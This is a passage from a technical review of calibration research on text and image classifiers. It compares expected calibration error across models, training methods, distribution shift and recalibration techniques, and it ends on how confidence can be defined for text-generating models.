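| TwitterPPDB | 46,667 | 6.27 | 0.41 | 5.73 | 0.51 | 3.17 |
| CoLA | 8,551 | 2.25 | 0.07 | 4.31 | 0.22 | 4.90 |

Tiny had a lower ECE than Base on four of the six datasets, mostly by small margins. The CoLA figures mean little, because the test set has only 532 sentences and a perfectly calibrated model could have an ECE of about 3% by chance. The pattern is clearer in the ratio of ECE to error rate, which was higher for Base on five datasets, although Base made fewer errors on all six. On SST-2, Base was nearly as overconfident as a model with its accuracy can be.

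The larger models were better calibrated under distribution shift. After training on SNLI and testing on MNLI, Tiny had an ECE of 19.6% and Base 7.3%. Base's accuracy was 22 points higher than Tiny's (70% versus 48%), but if both models were overconfident throughout, its average confidence was only about 10 points higher (77% versus 67%). Size mattered much less when the models were trained on QQP and tested on TwitterPPDB, where all six had ECEs between 7.6% and 10.0%.

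*Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models* (Xiao, Liang and colleagues, 2022) extended the comparison to five families of models: BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet, ELECTRA and DeBERTa. Each had a base version of 109 to 140 million parameters and a large version of 335 to 350 million. The tasks were sentiment analysis (film reviews, shifted to restaurant reviews), natural language inference (MNLI, shifted to SNLI) and commonsense reasoning (SWAG, shifted to HellaSWAG).

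The large versions had slightly higher ECE on familiar data and lower ECE under shift, as in the BERT study. On commonsense reasoning, however, the large versions were clearly better calibrated on familiar data too. Xiao and colleagues take this to mean that larger models are more aware of their uncertainty when they reason. A simpler possibility is that larger models had more accuracy to gain on SWAG, and ECE falls when accuracy rises faster than confidence. In image classification, *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) also found that calibration tends to get worse with size in models trained from scratch, and it attributes a pretrained model's better calibration to pretraining, not size.

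Among the five families, BERT had the highest ECE on familiar data and the smallest pretraining corpus, 16 gigabytes compared with 85 to 161 for the others. ELECTRA, which learned to detect words that another model had replaced, had the lowest or nearly the lowest ECE on every task. XLNet's calibration worsened the most under shift. The families differ in corpus, pretraining task and design, so these rankings don't show what caused the differences in calibration.

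### BERT on smaller datasets

Kong, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data*, found BERT Base much more overconfident than Desai and Durrett had:

| Dataset | Classes | Training examples | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) | ECE ÷ error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 20 | 9,051 | 84.55 | 11.61 | 0.75 |
| Web of Science (scientific articles) | 134 | 22,552 | 79.40 | 6.74 | 0.33 |
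| Yahoo (questions by topic) | 10 | 20,000 | 71.89 | 10.54 | 0.37 |

A small convolutional network trained on 15 of the 20 newsgroups, without BERT's pretraining, had an accuracy of 83.9% and an ECE of 4.0%, compared with 87.4% and 9.5% for BERT.

Kong and colleagues attribute BERT's poor calibration to its number of parameters, which lets it overfit a small set of labelled examples. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Desai and Durrett found BERT Base well calibrated in 2020 at the same size. Kong and colleagues trained for up to ten epochs (five on Yahoo), while Desai and Durrett trained for at most three, on datasets up to 60 times as large. Counting repeats, BERT processed far fewer examples on 20 Newsgroups (at most about 90,000) than on SNLI (as many as 1.6 million). But it could train on each one up to ten times, which gives a network more opportunity to raise its confidence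 on examples it already classifies correctly.

BERT also gave high confidence to its predictions for posts from the five newsgroups missing from its training data. Every prediction for such a post is wrong, so the usual definition of calibration would require a confidence of 0, which a softmax over the $K$ known classes can't produce. Kong and colleagues instead set the target at $1/K$, the lowest possible confidence.

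### Confidence and accuracy during fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa and T5 to fill a gap in a sentence. For a film review, the model had to complete "It was ..." with "good" or "bad". They varied the number of examples, training steps and trainable parameters, as well as the size of the model, and tracked confidence and accuracy separately.

Most of these experiments showed two stages. At first accuracy and confidence both rose, and ECE went up or down depending on which rose faster. Later accuracy leveled off but confidence kept rising, so ECE rose too. RoBERTa went through both stages on the Yahoo questions as the number of examples per topic grew from 0 to 2,048.

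The number of trainable parameters had a similar effect. Adapters are small trainable modules inside a network whose other weights stay fixed. Making them larger barely changed accuracy but raised confidence and ECE. Soft prompts, which are trainable vectors added to the input, have much less capacity. Adding more of them raised accuracy and confidence at nearly the same rate, and ECE fell.

Larger models had lower ECE where they were also much more accurate, as with T5 on SST-2 and MNLI. On Yahoo, where accuracy had levelled off, larger models were only more confident. This pattern supports the simpler explanation of Xiao and colleagues' result on commonsense reasoning, but it doesn't always hold. In the BERT study, accuracy on MNLI rose from 70% for Tiny to 84% for Base, but ECE also rose by a point. The largest model in any of these studies is a T5 with 3 billion parameters, so they don't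 show whether the same two stages appear when developers fine-tune the much larger language models of 2025 and 2026 as classifiers.

Chen and colleagues conclude that pretrained models "don't learn to become calibrated". ECE rises after accuracy has levelled off, which is good evidence for this. Their other evidence is that confidence in wrong answers rises throughout training. On MNLI, T5 ended with an average confidence of 97% in its right answers and 84% in its wrong ones.

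A perfectly calibrated model can still be highly confident in its wrong answers. If a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.90 and is right 90% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated, and its average confidence in its wrong answers is 0.90. If more training raises both its confidence and its accuracy to 95%, it becomes more confident in its errors but stays perfectly calibrated. Comparing a model's confidence in wrong answers with its confidence in right ones measures how well it ranks right answers above wrong ones. The conclusion therefore holds for the later stage of training but not for all of it.

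### Why some studies found good calibration

The studies that found low ECE on familiar data used large datasets and few epochs:

| Study | Model | Training examples | Epochs | ECE on familiar data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desai and Durrett | BERT Base | 73,546–549,368 | at most 3 | 2.5–2.7 |
| He and colleagues | RoBERTa Base | 73,546–549,368 | 3 | 1.4–2.4 |
| Dan and Roth | BERT Base | 8,551–549,368 | 2–4 | 1.5–8.1 |
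| Kong and colleagues | BERT Base | 7,010–22,552 | up to 10 | 6.7–11.6 |
| Chen and colleagues | T5 Base | 24,000–373,067 | not stated | 4.9–8.4 |

Dataset size seems to affect calibration even when the number of epochs is similar. In Dan and Roth's results for BERT Base, ECE was between 1.5% and 4.7% on the three largest datasets and between 4.3% and 8.1% on the three smallest. The datasets also differ in difficulty and label quality, so this is only suggestive.

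MNLI allows a closer comparison, because models in two of the studies were trained on nearly all of it. Dan and Roth's BERT Base had an accuracy of 84.0% and an ECE of 4.7%, while Chen and colleagues' T5 had 86.5% and 8.4%. Dan and Roth used 10 bins and Chen and colleagues used 100, but that doesn't explain the difference in ECE. T5's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 8.35 points, exactly its ECE, so its ECE would have been at least this high with any number of bins.

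Longer training is a likelier cause. Chen and colleagues' training curves for MNLI run to about 225,000 steps, which would be nearly ten epochs at Dan and Roth's batch size of 16. The models and the fine-tuning method also differed, and some of Chen and colleagues' reported numbers are wrong. They report an ECE of 9.50% for RoBERTa on MNLI, but ECE cannot be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, which they report as 10.34 points.

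Early stopping, like training for few epochs, can end training before confidence rises far above accuracy. Desai and Durrett used held-out data to decide when to stop. Dan and Roth used it to choose the number of epochs, which can have the same effect. Xiao and colleagues allowed up to five epochs but also stopped early.

He et al. observed a model that became increasingly overconfident during fine-tuning but was still well calibrated on familiar data at the end. As they fine-tuned RoBERTa on Quora questions, its average confidence rose over three epochs on familiar questions, on tweets and on unrelated Wikipedia text. Its final ECE on the familiar test set was only 2.4%.

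Confidence approached 100% on the Wikipedia text, where no answer made sense. It was higher there than on the Quora questions throughout training, so neither early stopping nor a single temperature could have corrected this order. Similarly, a T5 that Chen and colleagues trained on film reviews was 84% confident in its predictions on strings of random words.

Calibration also depends on the test data. Chen and colleagues' T5, trained on MNLI, was right on 31% of a set of deliberately difficult sentence pairs, with an average confidence of 86%. When they trained RoBERTa on a difficult sentiment dataset, its ECE was 17.1% on familiar data but 12.5% and 9.3% on two easier sets of reviews. T5's ECE rose on one of the easier sets, from 8.4% to 8.7% before temperature scaling and from 1.0% to 3.4% after it, which contradicts their statement that ECE fell for every method when the new data were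 easier.

### Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

Temperature scaling lowers confidence by the same rule for every input. An ensemble can lower it selectively. The developer trains several networks separately and averages their probabilities. For $M$ networks,

$$\max_k \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_k^{(m)} \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \max_k\, p_k^{(m)}$$

where $p_k^{(m)}$ is the probability that network $m$ gives to class $k$. The left side is the ensemble's confidence and the right side is the average confidence of its members. The two are equal if all members favour the same class. For example, if five two-class networks each have a confidence of 0.95 and agree, the ensemble's confidence is also 0.95. If one of them disagrees, it drops to 0.77.

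Ensembles had worked well for networks without pretraining. Xiao and colleagues averaged five fine-tuned transformers. The ensemble made fewer errors but lowered ECE less than temperature scaling did. They attribute this to all five members starting from the same pretrained weights, which makes their predictions strongly correlated. Networks trained from scratch start from different random weights. *Bag of Tricks for In-Distribution Calibration of Pretrained Transformers* (2023) also gives the shared pretrained weights as a reason to test ensembles again on pretrained models.

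Xiao and colleagues offer the explanation only as a possibility, but other results are consistent with it. For T5 on MNLI, Chen and colleagues report an average confidence of 94.85% for a single model and 94.82% for an ensemble. By the inequality above, the ensemble's confidence would have been lower if its members had often disagreed. ECE also hardly changed, from 8.35% for the single model to 8.28% for the ensemble. A direct test would combine models from separate pretraining runs, which take a lot of compute.

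Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Dropout is normally used only during training, but here the developer leaves it on at test time, runs each input through the network several times and averages the probabilities. With ten runs per input, this lowered ECE more than ensembles did in Xiao and colleagues' experiments, but less than temperature scaling. Kong and colleagues found the same order on five of their six datasets. On 20 Newsgroups, for example, Monte Carlo dropout lowered BERT's ECE from 11.6% to 9.2%, and temperature scaling lowered it to 8.2%. Temperature scaling also takes much less computation, since it needs one run per input instead of ten.

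Xiao and colleagues also tested replacing the fixed weights of the last layers with probability distributions and averaging 50 runs, which made calibration worse.

### Focal loss and other changes to training

Xiao and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT Base with five losses. One of these, focal loss, which Mukhoti and colleagues had used on image networks, multiplies the cross-entropy of each example by $(1 - p_y)^{\gamma}$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct label. Xiao and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 5 when $p_y$ is below 0.2 and to 3 otherwise. An example with $p_y = 0.1$ then keeps 59% of its cross-entropy, while one with $p_y = 0.9$ keeps only 0.1%.

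Unlike cross-entropy, focal loss isn't a proper loss. Suppose that the first of two classes is correct 80% of the time. With $\gamma = 3$, a network that gives this class a probability of $q$ has an expected loss of

$$-0.8\,(1-q)^3 \log q \;-\; 0.2\,q^3 \log(1-q)$$

This is lowest at $q \approx 0.59$, so a network that fitted the data perfectly would be underconfident by 21 percentage points. Focal loss improves calibration only when this bias offsets overconfidence from another source, such as overfitting. That may be why it improved calibration in Mukhoti and colleagues' image networks but worsened it in their small sentiment network.

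Focal loss gave BERT low ECE on all three tasks, on both familiar and shifted data, and Xiao and colleagues recommend it. Training on the Brier score calibrated BERT less well, although the Brier score is a proper loss.

The effect of label smoothing also depends on how overconfident a model is to begin with. Label smoothing raised BERT's ECE on familiar data in Desai and Durrett's experiments, but lowered it on all six of Kong and colleagues' datasets, for example from 11.6% to 6.2% on 20 Newsgroups.

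Kong and colleagues' method adds two terms to the loss. The first trains BERT on blends of two examples and their labels. The second penalizes high confidence on examples that have been shifted away from the training data. Of the nine methods they compared, theirs had the lowest ECE on five of the six datasets, between 3.0% and 4.4%. On Yahoo, a simple penalty on confident outputs did slightly better (3.0% against 3.4%).

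### Training a model to recognize errors

Instead of adjusting the classifier's probabilities, a developer can train a model to predict whether an answer is right. Chen and colleagues ran the classifier on held-out examples, recorded which answers were right, and used these records as training data. The second model sees the text and the proposed answer, and the probability it gives to "True" becomes the new confidence. For T5 on reviews of food sold on Amazon, the results in per cent were:

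| Method | Accuracy | Confidence in right answers | Confidence in wrong answers | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 91.0 | 97.0 | 82.1 | 4.9 |
| Temperature scaling | 91.0 | 92.3 | 73.2 | 1.4 |
| Small network reading T5's internal signals | 91.0 | 91.3 | 91.3 | 5.1 |
| Second T5 | 91.0 | 77.0 | 3.4 | 20.7 |
| One T5 trained on both tasks at once | 91.9 | 77.6 | 5.1 | 20.2 |

The small network was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, and its confidence was close to its overall accuracy, much like that of a base-rate predictor. When trained on less data, it had an ECE of only 1.7%, although its confidence still didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

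The second T5 separated right from wrong answers far better but had a much higher ECE. Chen and colleagues still prefer such methods, because confidence fell much more on wrong answers than on right ones.

This advantage may be smaller than it looks. If the second T5's confidences were mostly close to 0% or 100%, it gave about 30% of all answers a confidence near 0%, and about 70% of those answers were right. Recalibration would then have to raise the confidence of that whole group to about 70%. Average confidence would become roughly 93% in right answers and 72% in wrong ones, almost the same as with temperature scaling.

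The method also needs a lot of labelled data. The second model learned from about 79,000 held-out reviews, more than three times as many as the classifier had. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that developers with limited data would have to split it between the two tasks.

### Keeping the pretrained model's calibration

He and colleagues looked for the cause in how fine-tuning changes the pretrained network. Before fine-tuning, RoBERTa was fairly well calibrated at predicting hidden words, its original task. Its ECE was 3.9% on Wikipedia text and between 2.7% and 7.5% on the text of the six datasets from the 2020 study. They suggest that fine-tuning overwrites the features responsible for this good calibration, and tested methods that change the network less.

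LoRA trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original weights fixed. It lowered ECE from 2.4% to 1.1% on QQP but raised it from 1.4% to 5.1% on SWAG, and it reduced accuracy on both. A better approach was to keep training RoBERTa to predict hidden words while it learned the new task. When the hidden words came from Wikipedia text, this lowered ECE on TwitterPPDB from 10.1% to 1.3% and left accuracy about the same. On HellaSWAG, ECE fell less, from 8.8% to 5.2%.

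These gains are consistent with the idea that models lose earlier features during fine-tuning, but they don't prove it, because the method also penalizes large internal signals. That penalty could limit confidence whether or not the network retains those features.

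## 2021 to 2025: Image classifiers move from overconfidence towards underconfidence

Guo and colleagues tested their image networks on pictures much like the ones in the training data. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, asked what happens when the pictures change. They trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then tested them on 80 distorted versions of each test set, made with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortion got stronger. Across the 80 versions, expected calibration error (ECE) in per cent was:

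| Dataset | Method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No correction | 5.7 | 12.7 | 28.8 |
| | Temperature scaling | 2.2 | 4.9 | 18.0 |
| | Monte Carlo dropout | 2.1 | 3.4 | 17.4 |
| | Ensemble of ten | 3.1 | 3.7 | 11.0 |
| ImageNet | No correction | 5.7 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| | Temperature scaling | 3.1 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| | Monte Carlo dropout | 1.7 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
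| | Ensemble of ten | 2.2 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

A temperature fitted on clean images helped, but ECE still rose steeply as distortion increased. Ensembles were the best calibrated under distortion. Size alone doesn't explain their advantage, because networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under strong distortion. Xiao and colleagues' text ensembles, whose members shared pretrained weights, helped less.

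*Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios* (2020) also found that image networks recalibrated on familiar data were overconfident on shifted images. It proposes altering the held-out images before fitting the correction, which made the networks substantially better calibrated on shifted images.

In their text experiment, Ovadia and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on ten of the 20 newsgroups, where it was 95.5% accurate, and tested it on posts from the other ten. No answer to such a post can be right, so they reported no ECE. Instead, they measured how evenly the network spread its probability over the classes, and how accurate its more confident answers were on a mixture of familiar and new posts. Ensembles did best on the mixture and were the only method that consistently spread probability more evenly on the new posts. Temperature scaling made little difference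 to the spread. The experiment shows that a text model can fail to detect a change of topic. A year later, Desai and Durrett measured how calibration changes when the text shifts but the classes stay the same, which this experiment did not test.

### Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixer

By 2021, convolutional networks like ResNet were no longer the only top image classifiers. The Vision Transformer (ViT) cuts a picture into patches and processes them much as a text transformer processes words. MLP-Mixer also works on patches but uses only simple fully connected layers. Minderer and colleagues compared 180 models from 16 families and found that ViT and MLP-Mixer were among the most accurate and the best calibrated.

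Minderer and colleagues give figures for two ViTs on ImageNet. The smaller had an error rate of 19.4% and an ECE of 1.0%, and the larger had an error rate of 11.8% and an ECE of 1.7%. Guo and colleagues' ImageNet ResNet had an ECE of 5.5%. The true difference in ECE between the ViTs and the ResNet is probably a little bigger, because Minderer and colleagues used 100 bins instead of 15, which tends to raise ECE.

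The two ViTs fit a wider pattern. Within most families, larger models made fewer errors but had slightly higher ECE on familiar images. But on distorted images, larger models in most families were better calibrated, especially after temperature scaling. ViT and MLP-Mixer lost calibration more slowly than other families as the distortion increased. For some models, no other model had both higher accuracy and lower ECE on ImageNet. This mostly remained true for them on newly collected photographs, on drawings and sculptures, and on deliberately difficult pictures.

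The small loss of calibration on familiar images rarely matters in practice. Minderer and colleagues imagined a user who incurs a fixed penalty for setting a prediction aside, for example by sending a scan to a doctor, and a higher penalty for accepting a wrong one. They compared two sizes of BiT, a family of pretrained ResNets. The larger model's error rate was 8 points lower and its ECE was 0.9 points higher. Its total penalty was lower unless the user set aside more than about 70% of predictions.

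Changing the size of a BiT model never made it as well calibrated as a ViT of the same accuracy. Minderer and colleagues therefore speculate that a network's design affects its calibration, particularly whether it uses convolutions, though the model families also differ in their training.

### When pretraining helps

Minderer and colleagues also tested whether more pretraining data improves calibration. They compared BiT models pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images, all fine-tuned on ImageNet. More data made the models more accurate but did not consistently lower their ECE after temperature scaling. From the smallest dataset to the largest, the ECE was 1.85%, 1.82% and 1.85% for a small BiT, and 2.72%, 3.11% and 2.36% for a larger one.

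Training time had a clearer effect. More pretraining steps lowered the larger BiT's error rate from 23.2% to 17.6% but raised its ECE from 1.9% to 2.8%.

This seems to contradict Hendrycks and colleagues, who had found that pretraining at least halved the calibration error of networks for CIFAR and Tiny ImageNet. But those tasks have small training sets, and pretraining lets developers stop training on them before overconfidence grows much. In the BiT experiment, even the model with the least pretraining had learned from all 1.3 million ImageNet images, so there was less overconfidence for extra data to remove.

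Temperature scaling makes the two results look further apart than they are. The small BiT's ECEs are nearly constant after scaling, while Hendrycks and colleagues measured networks before any such correction. Pretraining probably reduced general overconfidence, which scaling also removes. This can't fully explain the difference, though, because Minderer and colleagues found no consistent effect of pretraining data before scaling either.

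These results most likely mean that pretraining improves calibration mainly when the task has a small dataset. Neither study tested this directly by training the same network, with and without pretraining, on progressively smaller subsets of ImageNet.

### ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT

EfficientNet-NoisyStudent was the exception among the model families in the 2021 comparison. It was clearly underconfident on ImageNet, and its ECE fell when the images were distorted. It was also the only family trained with label smoothing.

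Four years later Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found the same behaviour in three newer models. They compared them with three older ones on ImageNet, using 15 bins with equal numbers of predictions:

| Model | Design | Pretraining data | Usual error on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | convolutional | none | overconfident |
| Swin | transformer | none | overconfident |
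| ViT | transformer | ImageNet-21k | overconfident |
| BEiT | transformer | ImageNet-22k | underconfident |
| EVA | transformer | ImageNet-22k | underconfident |
| ConvNeXt | convolutional | ImageNet-22k | underconfident |

(ImageNet-21k and ImageNet-22k are two names for essentially the same dataset.)

ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 9.4%. If it was underconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 77%. The ViT was less accurate (81.8%) but had an ECE of 3.8%. Hekler and colleagues conclude that recent gains in accuracy have come with worse calibration, contrary to what Minderer and colleagues found.

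That conclusion holds only before recalibration. Temperature scaling, with a temperature below 1 to raise confidence, lowered ConvNeXt's ECE from 9.4% to 1.6% and the ViT's from 3.8% to 2.1%. After scaling, ConvNeXt was more accurate and slightly better calibrated than the ViT, which agrees with the 2021 study. The study also tested only six models, a small sample for claiming a general trade-off. It does show that some of the strongest image models had become underconfident, and that most of ConvNeXt's calibration error was a general bias that adjusting the temperature could correct. Scaling hardly changed Swin's calibration, however. Isotonic regression and splines (smooth curves), which are more flexible corrections, did better than temperature scaling on all six models.

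### Why shift can help and recalibration can harm

Distribution shift usually lowers accuracy more than confidence, which worsens the calibration of overconfident models but improves that of underconfident ones. On ImageNet-V2, a new set of photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet's, ECE fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points for the three newer models and rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points for the older ones. On artificially distorted images, the newer models' ECE fell as the distortion got stronger.

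An invented example shows what temperature scaling then does. Suppose a model with 1,000 classes gives every familiar picture a confidence of 0.77, spreads the rest evenly over the other classes, and is right 86% of the time. A temperature of 0.93 raises its confidence to 0.86. With lower confidence and accuracy on shifted pictures, the same temperature has these effects:

| Pictures | Accuracy | Confidence before | Gap before | Confidence after | Gap after |
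|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.86 | 0.77 | −0.09 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Mildly shifted | 0.76 | 0.69 | −0.07 | 0.80 | +0.04 |
| Severely shifted | 0.55 | 0.56 | +0.01 | 0.68 | +0.13 |

If scaling raises confidence by $d$, it reduces the gap between confidence and accuracy only where the model was underconfident by more than $d/2$. Where the model was underconfident by less than that, scaling overshoots by more than the original gap.

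Hekler and colleagues found that recalibrating on clean images greatly improved ConvNeXt's calibration on ImageNet-V2 but worsened it on ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassifies them. Without recalibration, ConvNeXt was still underconfident on ImageNet-A, so recalibration must have raised its confidence too far. For EVA, temperature scaling raised ECE by 1.8 points at the fourth of five levels of distortion and by 3.4 points at the fifth. It worsened calibration even on ImageNet-V2.

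Recalibration helped the older ResNet and ViT on both sets. They were overconfident, so recalibration lowered their confidence, and this correction mattered more under shift. The image results of Ovadia and colleagues follow the same pattern. Those of *Breast Ultrasound AI Under Dataset Shift* may too, since temperature scaling helped more on data from outside the original source than on data from within it. Whether recalibration is safe under shift therefore depends largely on whether it raises or lowers confidence.

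A falling ECE under shift is also weak evidence of robustness. Minderer and colleagues warned that an underconfident model may simply be biased in a way that suits a particular amount of shift. Hekler and colleagues have better evidence that the newer models are robust. The gap between confidence and accuracy changed less under shift in these models than in the older ones, and after recalibration their ECE stayed lower even under severe shift. But part of their advantage on ImageNet-A comes from how the dataset was built, since its photographs were selected because a ResNet-50 misclassified them, and the older group includes a ResNet-50.

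### Medical images

Hekler and colleagues then fine-tuned ResNet, ConvNeXt, ViT and BEiT on breast ultrasound (780 images, two classes), chest X-rays (5,586, two classes), skin lesions (10,015, seven classes) and retinal scans (109,309, four classes). The two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the transformers on all four datasets. Minderer and colleagues had suspected the opposite about convolutions.

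The newer models also behaved differently under shift. When Hekler and colleagues distorted the skin images, ECE rose with the error rate for every model, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. They infer that the newer models' behaviour on distorted ImageNet pictures comes from their training, especially on large amounts of similar data, and not from their design. The inference is reasonable because only the training and the data changed.

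Other medical studies give mixed support for convolutional networks:

- On thyroid cells, *An early evaluation of MedSigLIP in thyroid cytology* reports an ECE of 8.2% for a ViT, compared with 4.4% for a ResNet-50 and 5.2% for EfficientNet, another convolutional network. But the lowest, 2.5%, belonged to MedSigLIP, a transformer pretrained on medical data.
- For forecasting glaucoma, *Sparse-Observation Multi-Horizon Glaucoma Progression Forecasting with Biologically Constrained Temporal Consistency* reports 5.0% for ConvNeXt and 7.3% for a ViT. Two other convolutional networks did far worse, MobileNet with 15.3% and EfficientNet with 30.4%.

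The breast ultrasound result deserves the least weight because its test set has only 156 images (a fifth of 780), or about ten per bin. With so few, a perfectly calibrated model with 90% accuracy in every bin would have an ECE of about 7% by chance. *Independent evaluation of machine learning and deep learning models* used the same images and found higher ECE on them than on two larger datasets for all five of its models. It gives the small number of images per bin as one reason.

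### What makes image models underconfident

Hekler and colleagues name design, pretraining, augmentation (altering the training pictures) and regularization (measures against overfitting) as possible causes of underconfidence, but they tested none of them. Comparing their models makes some explanations unlikely. ConvNeXt is convolutional and the other two underconfident models are transformers, so underconfidence doesn't require either design. The overconfident ViT was pretrained on essentially the same large dataset as the underconfident models, so pretraining on that dataset isn't enough to cause underconfidence. BEiT and EVA learned to fill in hidden parts of pictures, but ConvNeXt didn't and is still underconfident.

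Training on softened labels is a better candidate, because experiments have shown that it can cause underconfidence. One way to soften labels is mixup, which blends two training pictures $x_i$ and $x_j$ and their labels in the same proportion:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

A blend of 70% cat and 30% dog gets a label of 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog. For each pair, the computer draws $\lambda$ at random from a Beta distribution with parameter $\alpha$. Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019), in *On Mixup Training*, trained an 18-layer ResNet with different settings and measured accuracy and ECE in per cent:

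| Training | CIFAR-10, accuracy | CIFAR-10, ECE | CIFAR-100, accuracy | CIFAR-100, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 95.1 | 2.3 | 78.3 | 4.9 |
| Mixup, α = 0.4 or 0.5 | 96.2 | 1.9 | 79.6 | 3.5 |
| Mixup, α = 1 | 96.0 | 10.0 | 79.5 | 9.1 |
| Label smoothing, 0.1 | 95.5 | 8.9 | 79.1 | 6.6 |

(The milder mixup used 0.4 on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on CIFAR-100.)

Mild mixup improved calibration, and strong mixup made the network underconfident. With strong mixup on CIFAR-10, ECE was 10 percentage points and the error rate was 4%. Overconfidence can't add more to ECE than the error rate, so at least 6 of the 10 points must come from underconfidence.

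The distribution of $\lambda$ may explain why $\alpha$ matters so much. With $\alpha = 1$, all proportions are equally likely, and only 10% of blends are at least 95% one picture, compared with 36% when $\alpha = 0.4$. Strong mixup therefore gives a network few nearly pure pictures from which to learn that it can be more confident about them.

Thulasidasan and colleagues also tested the effect of the labels separately from that of the pictures by blending the pictures but giving each blend the hard label of the picture that made up more of it. This did not improve calibration, so the soft labels were essential to the earlier improvement.

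Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration*, found that only the networks trained with mixup were underconfident on CIFAR-100, and that combining them in ensembles made the predictions more underconfident. An ensemble can't be more confident than its members are on average, but it is usually more accurate, so the underconfidence grows. Label smoothing also harmed the calibration of ensembles. AugMix, a strong form of augmentation that keeps hard labels, did not cause underconfidence. On ImageNet, adding mixup to an ensemble raised ECE only from 2.0% to 2.1%, so mixup doesn't always produce a calibration error as large as ConvNeXt's.

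Label smoothing could account for most of that error. With 1,000 classes and the common strength of 0.1, smoothing lowers a high probability $p$ to about $0.9p$. An otherwise calibrated model with ConvNeXt's accuracy of 86.2% would then have an average confidence of 77.6%, close to the 77% estimated above. This assumes that ConvNeXt's developers used that strength in fine-tuning and that the network had no overconfidence to offset the reduction. Older networks were overconfident, which may be why the Inception network that Müller and colleagues trained with the same strength had an ECE of only 3.5%.

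Minderer and colleagues trained EfficientNets on ImageNet with different amounts of smoothing. More smoothing lowered confidence, and the amount that gave the lowest ECE depended on how distorted the test images were. After temperature scaling, the network trained without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every level of distortion. They advise developers to train without smoothing and recalibrate afterwards. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* mentions other evidence that training methods like smoothing can combine badly with later recalibration.

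Mixup and label smoothing have been shown to cause underconfidence in some image networks, but they are only suspected of causing it in ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT. Settling the question would require retraining these models without each technique in turn, which Hekler and colleagues thought would take too much compute for their study. Repeating only the fine-tuning without label smoothing would take much less compute and would show how much of the underconfidence comes from that stage.

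Not all recent image models have become underconfident. *CalibrateMix* (2025) studies models that learn from a few labelled pictures and many unlabelled ones. On ImageNet, three such methods had ECEs between 9.4% and 10.5%, and the paper shows examples of wrong answers given with over 98% confidence. Choosing which training pictures to blend lowered one method's ECE from 9.4% to 8.5%. *FedLAS* (2026) argues that earlier forms of label smoothing address only overconfidence, and proposes one that adjusts the amount of smoothing for each picture according to whether the network is overconfident or underconfident.

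### Size and shift in image and text models

Model size has much the same effect on calibration in vision and language models. Minderer and colleagues found that in most families of image classifiers, larger models were slightly worse calibrated on familiar data and better calibrated under distribution shift. Dan and Roth, and Xiao and colleagues, found the same pattern in most of their tests of fine-tuned text models.

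Accuracy may explain the pattern in both text and images. The larger BERT gained more accuracy than confidence on shifted text, and Minderer and colleagues found that more accurate models were also better calibrated on shifted images. The pattern has exceptions in both fields. Larger text models were also better calibrated on familiar commonsense questions, and larger models in one image family, trained on social media hashtags, were also better calibrated on familiar images.

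On familiar data, the text models BERT and RoBERTa were slightly overconfident, while the image models ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT were underconfident. The text models became more overconfident under shift. But Desai and Durrett had already made RoBERTa underconfident on familiar data by adding label smoothing, and its ECE on commonsense questions then fell under shift instead of rising. The data and the network were the same with and without smoothing, so a change in training alone can reverse how a model's calibration responds to shift.

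## 2019 to 2024: What confidence means when a model writes text

A classifier picks from a fixed list of classes, and its confidence is the probability of its pick. A language model that writes its own answer has no such list. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of France, and it would write these answers with these probabilities:

| Written answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| Paris | 0.40 |
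| It's Paris | 0.30 |
| The capital of France is Paris | 0.20 |
| Rome | 0.10 |

A model might give three wordings of the same answer a total probability of 0.90, with the most likely wording at 0.40. If the model is right on 90% of questions like this one, it is calibrated when confidence is measured by the total, but underconfident by 50 percentage points when confidence is measured by the most likely wording alone.

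Adding up the probabilities of every wording is impractical, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ texts of ten tokens. The probability of a single token is not a substitute, because it depends on the tokens before it. In the example, "Paris" has a probability of 0.40 as the first word but close to 1 after "The capital of France is".

### Machine translation

This problem came up in translation systems before it did in large language models. Kumar and Sarawagi (2019), in *Calibration of Encoder Decoder Models for Neural Machine Translation*, tested six publicly available systems (five recurrent networks and one transformer). They gave each system the correct translation up to some point and checked the probabilities it assigned to the next token. Their version of expected calibration error (ECE) covers every token in the vocabulary, weighted by its probability, instead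 of only the most probable one.

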